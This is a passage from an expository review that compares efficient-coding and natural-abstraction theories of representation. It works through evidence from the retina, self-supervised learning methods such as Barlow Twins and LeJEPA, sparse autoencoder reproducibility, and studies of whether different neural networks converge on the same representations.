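An eye that sent as much new information as possible would report the coin. The lamp's state is the best candidate for a concept, because it is the only one of these signals that neighbouring moments share. A predictive coder for the lamp would report only its changes, so no single report would show whether the lamp was on. A receiver that knew the lamp's starting state and remembered every change could work out its current state, and would then have the same 0.53 bits about the next moment. But if one report were lost, the receiver would be wrong about the lamp until another was lost.

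So predictive coding moves the conflict without removing it. The system as a whole must still contain the predictable part, in its wiring or its memory, but the neurons that transmit errors need not. Salisbury and Palmer note that the retina gets little or no feedback from the brain, so its models of the input must be built into its own circuits. The theories can still give different advice about what a particular group of neurons should send, and experiments can test this by measuring how much the neurons' activity reveals about the future.

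### Information about the future

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a series of observations:

I_pred = H(past) + H(future) − H(past, future).

Bialek and colleagues argue that information with no bearing on the future is useless to an organism, because acting takes time. The information that does bear on the future is redundancy in the input across time. If a code removed all redundancy over time from its signals, each signal, read alone, would carry no information about the next.

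Carol's coin of unknown bias shows how little of what an observer sees may be predictive. A thousand flips have an entropy of about 726 bits but contain only about 4.4 bits about all later flips, and these bits are all about the bias. Another thousand flips would double the entropy but add only half a bit of predictive information. Bialek and colleagues show that predictive information grows logarithmically whenever the data allow an observer to learn a model with a finite number of parameters. More generally, *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* explains that the predictive share of the total information tends to zero as observations accumulate.

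The information bottleneck is a method for finding the part worth keeping. Tishby and colleagues start with a signal X and a second variable Y that determines what is relevant, such as photographs of faces and the names of the people in them. They look for a summary Z of the signal that minimises

I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term penalizes the amount of information in the summary, and the second rewards information about Y. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 the best summary contains no information, and as β grows it becomes more detailed. If X is the past and Y is the future, the method finds summaries that hold the most information about the future for the total amount of information they contain.

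This is closer to natural abstraction than it may seem. If Z is a function of the past, the quantity to minimise can be rearranged as

H(Z | future) + (β − 1) I(past;future | Z) − (β − 1) I(past;future).

The last term doesn't depend on Z. The first is Z's redundancy error for someone who sees only the future, and the middle term contains Z's mediation error. For any β above 1, the best summary of this kind therefore minimizes a weighted sum of Wentworth and Lorell's two errors, with the past and the future as the two parts of the world. This follows from the definitions and does not come from the literature on either theory. In the lamp example, the best summary keeps the lamp and drops the coin if β is large enough.

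### Prediction in the retina

Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, tested whether the retina uses its limited capacity well for prediction. They showed salamander retinas a dark bar that moved like a weight on a spring under random kicks. The bar's current position and velocity contain all the information its past provides about its future path, but representing them exactly would take infinitely many bits. How well a rough representation predicts the bar's motion depends on how its bits are divided between the two. A representation with 0.42 bits about the past has 0.40 bits about the bar's state a sixtieth of a second later if it favours position, but only 0.18 if it favours velocity.

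To measure predictive information, Palmer and colleagues made 30 futures and joined 100 different pasts to each. One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past. A code with that much information about the past can carry at most 0.097 bits about the future, and the group reached 98% of this limit, give or take 39 percentage points. Each of the 53 recorded cells belonged to at least one group close to its limit.

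The margin of error is wide, not every group did this well, and a single bar is much simpler than a natural scene. But responding to light doesn't automatically produce good predictions. Salisbury and Palmer compared the real cells with a standard model in which each cell filters the light and converts the result into a firing rate. No group of model cells captured as much information about the future as the best real groups.

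In retinas shown a film of fish, the activity of groups of cells also carried information about their own activity hundreds of milliseconds later. Salisbury and Palmer point out that an ideal predictive coder's output would not be predictable in this way if the statistics of the input stayed the same. They describe predictive coding and coding for information about the future as nearly opposite. In pure noise, for example, a predictive coder would respond to unexpected values that carry no information about the future. Both kinds of code should respond to a surprising change, however, because it is unexpected and also informative about what comes next.

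This is compatible with Dan, Atick and Reid's finding that, in cats, cells one relay later respond to films with activity that is almost uncorrelated over time. They measured one cell at a time, whereas Palmer and colleagues found that larger groups of cells carried much more predictive information per impulse than small ones. A group's activity can therefore be predictable even if each cell's looks random.

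Palmer and colleagues also imagined a single neuron that either fires or stays silent, and calculated how well it could summarise four ganglion cells to predict their next responses. They tried all 65,536 possible rules for each group of four. The best rule kept 82% of the predictive information on average. Some of the resulting neurons responded to long stretches of motion at a constant speed. The calculation therefore identified a meaningful feature of the world using only the information that the cells' present activity shares with their future activity.

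Changing the objective can also reverse the advice about correlations. Chalk, Marre and Tkačik (2018), in *Toward a unified theory of efficient, predictive, and sparse coding*, combined several theories in one mathematical framework. According to IST Austria's *Unifying the theories of neural information encoding* (2017), the best code in this framework depends on the noise, the goal and the complexity of the signal, and each older theory covers only part of the range. Chalk and colleagues found that an efficient code for the past always removes correlations when noise is low, while a code for the future may remove or add them, depending on the statistics of the stimulus. For naturalistic films, the two goals also led to different responses to motion and different degrees of sparseness.

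The whitening example with two receptors suggests why the statistics matter. If the sum of their signals persists over time while the difference changes unpredictably from moment to moment, a code meant to predict the future should amplify the sum, which is what the receptors share. If the difference persists and the sum changes unpredictably, the code should amplify the difference, as whitening does.

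### Greater sensitivity to what varies more

Whitening makes a visual system less sensitive to the patterns that vary most. But in *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014) found that people were more sensitive to the texture patterns that varied most. They whitened photographs of a savannah in Botswana, made every pixel black or white, and measured nine statistics of two-by-two blocks of pixels in each patch. Matches between horizontal and vertical neighbours varied most from patch to patch, followed by matches between diagonal neighbours, then a relation among all four pixels. Relations among three pixels varied least.

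Four people then tried to find an area of artificial texture against random pixels, or the reverse, in images shown for 120 milliseconds. Their sensitivity to the statistics followed the same order. With a single scaling factor, the variability in the photographs also predicted the relative sizes of these sensitivities, with agreement of at least 0.987 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Hermundstad and colleagues explain the difference from whitening by where the noise enters. In bright light, the main limit on the eye is the capacity of the optic nerve, and amplifying a weak signal before it enters the nerve raises it above the noise added later. But to perceive a texture, the brain has to estimate a statistic from a limited patch, so the estimate is noisy from the start and amplification cannot remove the noise. For example, an estimate of a correlation from 100 independent pairs of black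 and white pixels is typically off by about 0.1. A correlation that varies by 0.3 between patches stands out against this error, but one that varies by 0.05 does not. If resources are limited, more of them should go to the more variable statistic. Noise in the receptors has a similar effect in dim light, when the best code for two receptors favours their sum over their difference.

Sampling noise alone would not produce this result, because an ideal observer with unlimited resources would be equally sensitive to all nine statistics. Hermundstad and colleagues measured people's judgements rather than neural activity. They attribute the effect to the cortex partly because the task requires combining information across areas that are probably larger than retinal receptive fields. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* (Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian, 2022) describes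 a later experiment with three grey levels, which tested more than 300 combinations of statistics and found an excellent match for most of them.

The two theories are closer for these textures, because either half of a large uniform patch has nearly the same statistics as the whole, which makes the statistics approximate redunds over the two halves. Tesileanu and colleagues make the related point that one image is usually enough to identify a texture. But efficient coding ranks the variables that satisfy Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, while the conditions themselves do not. A statistic that is almost the same in every patch is little help in identifying a patch, even if an observer can estimate it reliably from either half. People are also very insensitive to some complex statistics that vary a lot but are predictable from simpler ones, as efficient coding would suggest.

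### Different subjects and different choices

Some apparent disagreements would remain even if a system could keep everything, because they are about how to encode information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information a representation carries from how easily other parts of the system can use it. For example, the retina's output contains information about object identity, but not in a form that a simple weighted sum can extract. The two theories address different questions here, since the conditions for a natural latent do not cover format, and the efficiency of the retina's code does not determine whether "dog" is a good concept.

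The two theories' advice about what to keep depends on the objective and on how someone divides up the world. Suppose the owner of the coffee-stained copy of the letter will read it again tomorrow. The natural latent over the two copies leaves out the stain because it is on only one of them. But the stain will still be there tomorrow, so it helps predict tomorrow's view of that copy, and a natural latent over today's and tomorrow's views would include it. A code for predictive information and a concept defined by redundancy therefore give the same advice here if both divide the world into today and tomorrow. A code that maximises information about the present view would treat the stain no differently from a passing shadow.

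Which future a system has to predict also matters. A correlation may help an animal predict the next second but fail when the animal moves somewhere else. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, propose that a system relying on such correlations has to use more and more of its code for exceptions as its surroundings vary, so stable structure eventually takes less code to represent. If they are right, efficient codes should resemble good concepts most closely in systems that have to predict many different environments with limited resources.

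## What do networks learn when they are trained on one principle or both?

Unlike with a retina, researchers can choose what an artificial network learns to do. Since the early 1990s they have trained networks to find information that several parts of the input share, to remove redundancy from their own outputs, or to do both.

### Agreement between neighbouring patches

In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton assumed that different parts of the sensory input have common causes in the world. They gave small network modules different parts of the input and trained the modules to produce outputs that agreed, without giving them the right answers. The parts could be neighbouring patches of an image, successive views of a rotating object, or even sight and touch.

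They tested this on random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of random-dot pictures, one for each eye. Only the shift of the dots between the two pictures shows the depth of the surface. The dots in one patch are unrelated to those in the next, but neighbouring patches of a smooth surface have nearly the same depth, so the modules can make their outputs agree by representing depth. The network learned to detect the depth of curved surfaces with no prior knowledge of a third dimension.

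Depth in these pictures is an approximate natural latent. It can be inferred from each patch, and once an observer knows the depth, the dots in one patch give no information about the dots in another. A code that kept as much information as possible about each patch would have used most of its capacity on the dots.

Agreement has a trivial solution, since modules that always output zero agree perfectly. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, explain how the early work avoided it. If two modules have one output each, a and b, their loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

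log Var(a − b) − log Var(a + b).

When both outputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, this loss equals log[(1 − r)/(1 + r)]. It is zero for uncorrelated outputs and falls without limit as r approaches 1. Shrinking both outputs by the same factor does not change the loss. With several outputs per module, the loss uses determinants of covariance matrices instead of variances, and it then also favours uncorrelated outputs within each module. The 1992 approach therefore already partly combined both principles, but Zbontar and colleagues could not get this loss to work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

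### Barlow Twins

Zbontar and colleagues named their own method after Horace Barlow. It makes two distorted views of every photograph, for example by cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours, and passes both through the same network. For each pair of output units i and j, it then calculates Cᵢⱼ, the correlation across many photographs between unit i's response to the first view and unit j's response to the second. The loss is

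L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

The first sum, over the diagonal of the correlation matrix, is smallest when every unit responds to both views in the same way. Minimizing it preserves input redundancy, because each unit has to carry something that survives the distortions. The second sum, over the off-diagonal entries, is smallest when different units are uncorrelated, so minimizing it removes code redundancy. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums.

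Suppose a network has two units, with C₁₁ = 0.9, C₂₂ = 0.8, C₁₂ = 0.3 and C₂₁ = 0.2. The diagonal terms add up to 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and the off-diagonal terms to 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13, so the loss is 0.05 + 0.13λ. The table shows some extreme cases, calculated from the formula. P and Q are independent properties of the photograph that both views show, each with variance 1.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | C₁₁, C₁₂ / C₂₁, C₂₂ | Diagonal loss | Off-diagonal loss |
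|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P | P | 1, 1 / 1, 1 | 0 | 2λ |
| A detail of one crop | Another such detail | 0, 0 / 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (P + Q)/√2 | (P − Q)/√2 | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The full loss rules out the second code, which has two copies of P and nothing about Q, and the third, which contains only accidents of the cropping. The second would be perfect without the off-diagonal terms, and the third would be perfect without the diagonal terms. But the loss is the same for the first code and the last, in which each unit mixes the two properties. The same problem arises in Chan, Lang and Jenner's gear example, because speed plus temperature is as redundant as speed alone.

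Zbontar and colleagues trained networks with each version of the loss. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier, which uses only weighted sums of the network's features, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The classifier was right 71.4% of the time when the loss included both kinds of terms, 57.3% with only the diagonal terms, and 0.1% with only the off-diagonal terms, the same as guessing.

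So a network that removes redundancy from its code without having to keep shared information can learn nothing useful about objects. The opposite failure is milder than the table suggests, perhaps because the classifier's input is 2,048 features from a layer before the outputs that the loss applies to. A further small network converts these features into the 8,192 outputs whose correlations enter the loss, so the earlier layer can keep information that the outputs drop. Because the loss applies only to the outputs, good accuracy doesn't show that the useful features are uncorrelated.

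With so many outputs, even a small λ matters. Zbontar and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.005, which would barely penalize duplication in a network with two units. But with 8,192 units there are about 67 million off-diagonal terms, so the penalty would be about 335,000 if every unit copied the same property, compared with only 8,192 if no unit agreed across views.

Decorrelation also lets the code carry more of the information that the views share. Like the two receptors in the whitening example, correlated Gaussian units have less joint entropy than uncorrelated ones with the same variances. Zbontar and colleagues use this to relate their loss to the information bottleneck. They want features whose entropy is high overall but low once the photograph is known, since any remaining variation must come from the distortions. Within this loss, removing redundancy from the code therefore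 helps preserve redundancy in the input.

Accuracy kept rising with more output units, even though the earlier layer still had only 2,048 features. The extra outputs can be uncorrelated with the others but not independent of them, because all are functions of the same features. BYOL, a rival method, makes agreement work without an explicit decorrelation term. It avoids constant outputs by treating its two networks differently, and it reached 74.3% on the same test, compared with 73.2% for Barlow Twins after longer training.

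### Why a linear readout can be enough

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2021) proved in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* that shared information can be easy to use as well as present. They considered two views, X and Z, and a label Y to be predicted later. Let ε_X be the mean squared difference between the best prediction of Y from X alone and the best prediction from both views, and define ε_Z in the same way. Their redundancy assumption is that both are small.

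This condition only requires each view to predict the label nearly as well as the two views together. It is weaker than requiring the label to be a redund, because neither view has to determine the label. For example, a document's author can meet the condition even if both halves of the document leave the same doubt about who wrote it.

Their argument begins with a roundabout way of predicting Y from X, which is to work out what X implies about Z and then predict Y only from that. The mean squared difference between this prediction and the best one from both views is at most

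ε_X + 2√(ε_X ε_Z) + ε_Z = (√ε_X + √ε_Z)².

To see why, let m be the best prediction from both views. Averaging m over what X implies about Z gives the best prediction from X, which is a root-mean-square distance of √ε_X from m. The roundabout method instead averages the best prediction from Z in the same way. That prediction is √ε_Z from m, and averaging both cannot move them further apart, so the roundabout prediction is at most √ε_X + √ε_Z from m. For example, if each view alone has an excess error of 0.01, the roundabout prediction has an excess error of at most 0.04.

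Contrastive learning supplies the features for this prediction. It trains a network to tell real pairs of views from fabricated ones, whose two members come from different examples. The best possible network calculates the logarithm of

p(x, z) / [p(x) p(z)],

which is the ratio Barlow used to define a suspicious coincidence. Tosh and colleagues choose m examples of the second view as landmarks and describe x by its ratios to them. Each ratio shows how much more likely x makes that landmark, so a weighted sum of the ratios approximates the roundabout prediction. The extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

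A weighted sum is enough to do the translation here, although Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee does not ensure that the calculation is feasible in general. The number of features needed depends on the mediator. If the views are independent given a hidden variable with k possible values, k features can represent the ratio exactly. In the earlier example of topics and words, the ratio for two words is 2 if they share a topic and 0 if they don't, and two features suffice.

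### Views that share too much

The theorem guarantees good predictions only for labels that both views reveal, and only if the network has solved its training problem. A real network may solve that problem well enough using only some of the shared information, as Tian, Sun and colleagues found in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020). They made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a single image that shared only the properties they chose with those frames. After contrastive training, they tested how well a linear readout could recover each property.

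| Shared by the two views | Errors in naming the digit | Errors in classifying the background | Error in locating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

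With ten digits and ten classes of background, guessing either one would be wrong about 90% of the time. The network learned the digit fairly well when the views shared only the digit, but its features contained almost no information about the digit when the views also shared the background. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background contains more information and offers a shortcut. If the background is enough to match a video with its partner, learning the digit as well hardly improves the score.

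The digit was equally redundant across the views in the first and last rows, so redundancy did not determine what the network learned. A natural latent over the two views would have to include the digit, the position and the background. A decorrelation term might have helped by penalising repeated copies of the background, but a photograph has enough detail to fill many uncorrelated units.

Tian and colleagues concluded that the best views share what a task needs and as little else as possible. In another experiment, they used pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches from the same photograph and varied the distance between them. Object-recognition accuracy rose and then fell as the patches moved apart, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels in each direction. Wentworth's emphasis on information that travels far involves a similar trade-off between too little distance and too much.

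Recoding colour also raised accuracy, from 81.5% when one view was an image's red channel and the other its green and blue channels, to 86.6% when one view was brightness and the other two colour-difference signals. The second division is similar to the sum and difference that Atick used to explain colour coding in the retina, and it leaves less mutual information between the views. Here, an efficient recoding of the input made it easier to learn concepts from agreement. But when Tian and colleagues trained a network to transform the brightness and colour-difference signals so that the views shared as little information as possible, accuracy fell to 84.3%. Adding a small number of labels to preserve the information the task needed raised it to 87.0%.

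### Information in only one view

Agreement can also discard something a task needs. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, studied data from different sources, such as the words of a speaker and a video of the speaker's face. Suppose that the features are ideal for matching the two sources, X₁ and X₂, and contain no information about the label beyond what the sources share. The information they carry about the label Y is then

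I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y|X₂) − I(X₂;Y|X₁).

Each of the two subtracted terms is the information about the label that one source provides and the other does not. For example, if sarcasm showed only in a speaker's face, features that kept only what the face and the words share would not capture it.

Liang and colleagues checked this on artificial data in which they knew which variables were shared. Features from SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, carried about 12.6 bits about the shared variables and 4.5 bits about those found only in the first source. SimCLR therefore lost much of the information specific to that source, but not all of it, since real networks keep more than the matching task requires. Liang and colleagues' own method learns separate features for shared and unshared information. Its shared features carried 10.1 bits about the shared variables, and the features reserved for the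 first source carried 7.8 bits about that source's own variables.

The benefit varied on real data. Accuracy rose from 50.1% to 60.5% for detecting humour in recorded talks, but only from 53.5% to 55.8% for detecting sarcasm in television clips. Predictions from hospital records improved by less than one percentage point. When labels were available during training, the method reached 69.9% on sarcasm, compared with 52.8% for a contrastive method that also used labels.

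The method still relies on agreement to find information that only one source contains. It compares a recording with an altered version of itself, then subtracts what the recording shares with the other source. For example, a sarcastic tone may be absent from the transcript but run through a whole sentence of speech. A natural latent over the transcript and the audio would leave the tone out, but one over two stretches of the audio could include it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against using a single pair of views for every purpose than against using redundancy as a guide to concepts.

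### Agreement with a constraint on spread

Recent methods still combine agreement with a constraint on the code, but the constraint has become stronger. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) train a network so that its features for each crop of a photograph are close to the average of its features for the larger crops. They also push the distribution of the features towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve equally wide in every direction. To do this, they project the features onto randomly chosen lines and compare each projection with a one-dimensional bell curve. A single weight balances the two training goals. Their largest reported ImageNet result, with a ViT-H/14 network, was 79% accuracy from a linear readout.

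The argument for this target is that nobody knows in advance what the features will be used to predict. If the features vary much less in some directions than in others, performance will always be worse on some task that depends on the weak directions. Barlow similarly wanted a code that would let an animal learn about events it could not anticipate.

The isotropic Gaussian is a demanding version of Barlow's factorial code. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) point out in *VISReg* that decorrelation constrains only pairwise statistics. For example, if one unit carries a Gaussian variable x and another carries (x² − 1)/√2, their correlation is zero, although the first completely determines the second. Barlow Twins' off-diagonal terms would not penalize this pair, but a test of the whole distribution would reject it because the second unit's values don't follow a bell curve. Like whitening, however,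 the Gaussian target allows any rotation of the units, so it does not push any individual unit to match a concept.

It is doubtful that independence is what makes these methods work. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that LeJEPA's features never reach the target. One reason is that its statistical test is weak. When Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 64-dimensional features that varied in only 32 dimensions, the test accepted 90% of the batches as isotropic.

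The other reason is that the two parts of the loss conflict. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a feature vector is independent of its direction. But the agreement term makes length depend on how ambiguous the photograph is, and ambiguous photographs tend to lie in particular directions, between the classes. The term for each photograph is proportional to ρ²D, where ρ is the length of its features and D is how much the directions of its views disagree. Suppose a clear photograph has D = 0.1, an ambiguous one has D = 0.4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. If the clear photograph gets the longer vector, the sum of ρ²D is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the ambiguous one gets it, the sum is 1 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.4 = 1.7.

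Das and Chaudhari replaced LeJEPA's test with separate penalties for length, direction and the dependence between them, and trained on 100 ImageNet categories.

| Constraint on the features | Accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA's original test | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and independence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

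The most accurate network had the least independent features, though the difference was only one percentage point. The dependence was useful because it let the length of the features serve as a measure of confidence. In a network trained on all 1,000 categories with a refined version of the method, a linear readout classified 76.7% of photographs correctly overall and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest features. The features still had to be spread out to prevent collapse, so their lengths and directions had to follow the distributions they would have in an isotropic Gaussian. But the network did better without the last step towards a factorial code. Among networks of the same size and length of training, the refined method still scored lower than iBOT, an older method that prevents collapse in other ways, by 76.7% to 79.8%.

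In *MM-LeJEPA*, Bai, Gong and colleagues (2026) derive a different exception to independence for networks that learn from both sound and video. Some tasks use content that the sound and video features share, such as a guitar that is both heard and seen. When Bai and colleagues include such tasks in LeJEPA's argument, the best target is still an isotropic Gaussian within each set of features, but matching features across the two sets are correlated.

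The size of that correlation follows from their assumptions. Let ω be the share of the tasks' sensitivity to the features that comes from shared content. Minimising their measure of prediction error with the total variance fixed gives

ρ = [√(1 + ω) − √(1 − ω)] / [√(1 + ω) + √(1 − ω)],

where ρ is now the correlation. With no shared content it is zero, and the target is LeJEPA's. If shared content accounts for 60% of the sensitivity, the best correlation is one third. Bai and colleagues report results competitive with other open methods on standard audio-visual tests. A code built to their target deliberately repeats part of what sound and video have in common, and it repeats more when more of the tasks depend on it.

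## Do the representations inside trained networks fit either theory?

Most networks learn to predict words or label pictures, and their training does not explicitly reward shared information or independent units. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether either pattern appears anyway. The predictions below follow from the two theories, although they do not appear in this form in either literature.

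| Theory and conditions | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction, for networks that learn from similar data | Each network's activity determines the variables that recur across the data | Two networks predict the data equally well, but one has no trace of a variable that many parts of the data reveal |
| Efficient coding, with tight capacity and low noise | Features have little statistical dependence | Features stay strongly dependent although the network is short of units |
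| Efficient coding, with a lot of noise | Units duplicate one another | Noisy networks spread information over their units without overlap |

A network with more units than its task needs can duplicate some of them with little loss. Duplicates in such a network therefore don't count against efficient coding, but without noise they aren't evidence for it either. The efficient-coding predictions also assume a penalty for using capacity, which an ordinary network, unlike an animal, usually doesn't have.

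A counterexample to the first prediction would be evidence against the hypothesis that trained networks are agents whose latents account for the dependence in the data. It would not refute Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which covers only such agents.

### Looking for concepts in a network's activity

A network's activity at one point is a long list of numbers, and few of them correspond to a concept on their own. Researchers often look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity h as

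h ≈ b + Σ zᵢeᵢ,

where b is a constant, each eᵢ is a direction in the space of possible activity, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature. Training keeps most of the zᵢ at zero. This is nearly the same model that Olshausen and Field fitted to patches of photographs, so the tool borrows an assumption from efficient coding to search for concepts. If its features turn out to be sparse, that says little about the network it was applied to.

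Kirchner used the condensation score to compare such features with principal components and random directions. For each dataset, Kirchner ran 50,000 short sequences through a model, turned each feature into an on-off signal, and defined its scope as the positions it correlated with. The score was the number of bits the features saved compared with storing every position separately.

The first dataset had seven planted yes-or-no facts, each true 15% of the time. One fact affected all eight positions in a sequence, two affected four positions each, and four affected two each. The sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving, far more than the other methods. It scored highest when each feature was on for 15% of the sequences, although the score was calculated without the true rate.

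On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder again beat principal components, which beat random directions, but the gaps were smaller. This held for a tiny language model and for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", which spans nearly the whole opening. The top principal component only indicated whether the last word was a function word, such as *the*.

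Principal components did best in the third test. GPT-2 small read five random words followed by a repeat of the first, so the shared fact was which of 50 words had appeared in both places. That fact carries 5.6 bits, and each method had four on-off features to describe it. The autoencoder used each feature for a single word. Four such features together carry only 0.56 bits, because 92% of the time none of them is on. The principal components were each on for about a fifth of the words, and four features like that can carry up to 2.9 bits. When Kirchner reduced the pool to eight words, the principal components' lead shrank, as the arithmetic would suggest, because four single-word features then carry 2 of the 3 bits.

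GPT-2's activity contained the shared fact whichever tool Kirchner used, so the ranking in this test reflects differences between the tools. A sparse autoencoder suits rare yes-or-no facts but uses its features inefficiently on a choice among many equally likely options. The choice of parts also matters. On random stretches of web text, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits, because the concepts in web text don't line up with word positions. The fifth word of one stretch has no particular relation to the fifth word of another.

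### Two readings of one network

Kirchner did not test the central claim of condensation theory, that two good descriptions of the same data contain the same concepts. An obvious first test is to train two autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points and compare their features.

Early results were discouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and found that only 30% of the features recurred across autoencoders. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a list of the features the network actually uses.

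Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order. Each had 16,384 features, with up to 64 active at once. They counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, an angle of up to 46°. Random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close.

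About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing some of the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable features. The stable features more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

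The unstable features together covered much the same set of directions from one autoencoder to the next, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the autoencoders recovered these almost perfectly every time. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and the features learned for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found the plane but divided it up differently. This doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises the same way.

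Chan, Lang and Jenner's gear example has the same ambiguity, since the sum and difference of speed and temperature are as redundant as speed and temperature themselves. Eisenstat's theorem likewise guarantees agreement about groups of latents but not about individual latents. The autoencoder results fit this pattern, but they don't test the theorem, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared directions and did not measure scopes or condensation scores.

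How much two autoencoders agree also depends on the rule that keeps their features sparse. The table compares four rules on the same layer of GPT-2, with about 60 features active on average.

| Rule for keeping features sparse | Variance of the activity explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise total activity | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keep only the 64 strongest | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
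| Train with several such limits at once | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learn a threshold for each feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

GPT-2 was the same in every row, so whether 52% or 81% of its concepts appear reproducible depends partly on the autoencoder. The autoencoder's size also affects the result. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features matched across starting points in autoencoders with 512 features, but only 54% did in those with 32,768, even though the number of matching features rose from 470 to 17,856.

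Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence that the stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned. As a control, they trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of stable features collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

### Do different networks agree?

Even if two autoencoders give matching results for GPT-2, other networks may not have the same concepts. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the idea that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. This is close to what natural-abstraction theory predicts, but Huh and colleagues measured similarity between items and did not look for natural latents.

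They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most like that picture, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most like that caption. They then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both sets. The overlap was larger for more capable language models. A lot of evidence now supports some convergence, but *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are converging to.

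Some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several standard scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Wider networks have more chance correlations, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and counting only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

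You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while the overall scores are global and use them. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links that two models share. This score rose with ability, as the neighbour score did. But when they also required the models to agree on the length of each shared link or the distance to each shared neighbour, the scores fell sharply. When a 10% mismatch cut a pair's weight by about 60%, 35% to 39% of the original agreement remained. When a 1% mismatch led to the same cut, less than 6% remained.

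Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raised a more serious objection in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With only 1,024 items, two models may have the same nearest neighbours because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues used 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models that both learned from pictures, or both from text, kept an overlap of 35% to 62%. The overlap among the nearest 1% of items stayed steady, so the vision and language models still shared broad categories, but they differed on finer ones. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

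This disagreement is harder to reconcile with the idea that all networks converge on one representation than with natural abstraction. If a caption doesn't mention the car's pose, a natural latent over the picture and the caption leaves the pose out because only the picture shows it. Natural abstraction therefore gives no reason to expect the language model to represent the pose.

Missing details don't seem to explain the whole gap, though. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for another set of photographs, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When they ranked all the distances between items, the agreement between vision and language models was 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. They concluded that vision and language models organise fine details differently.

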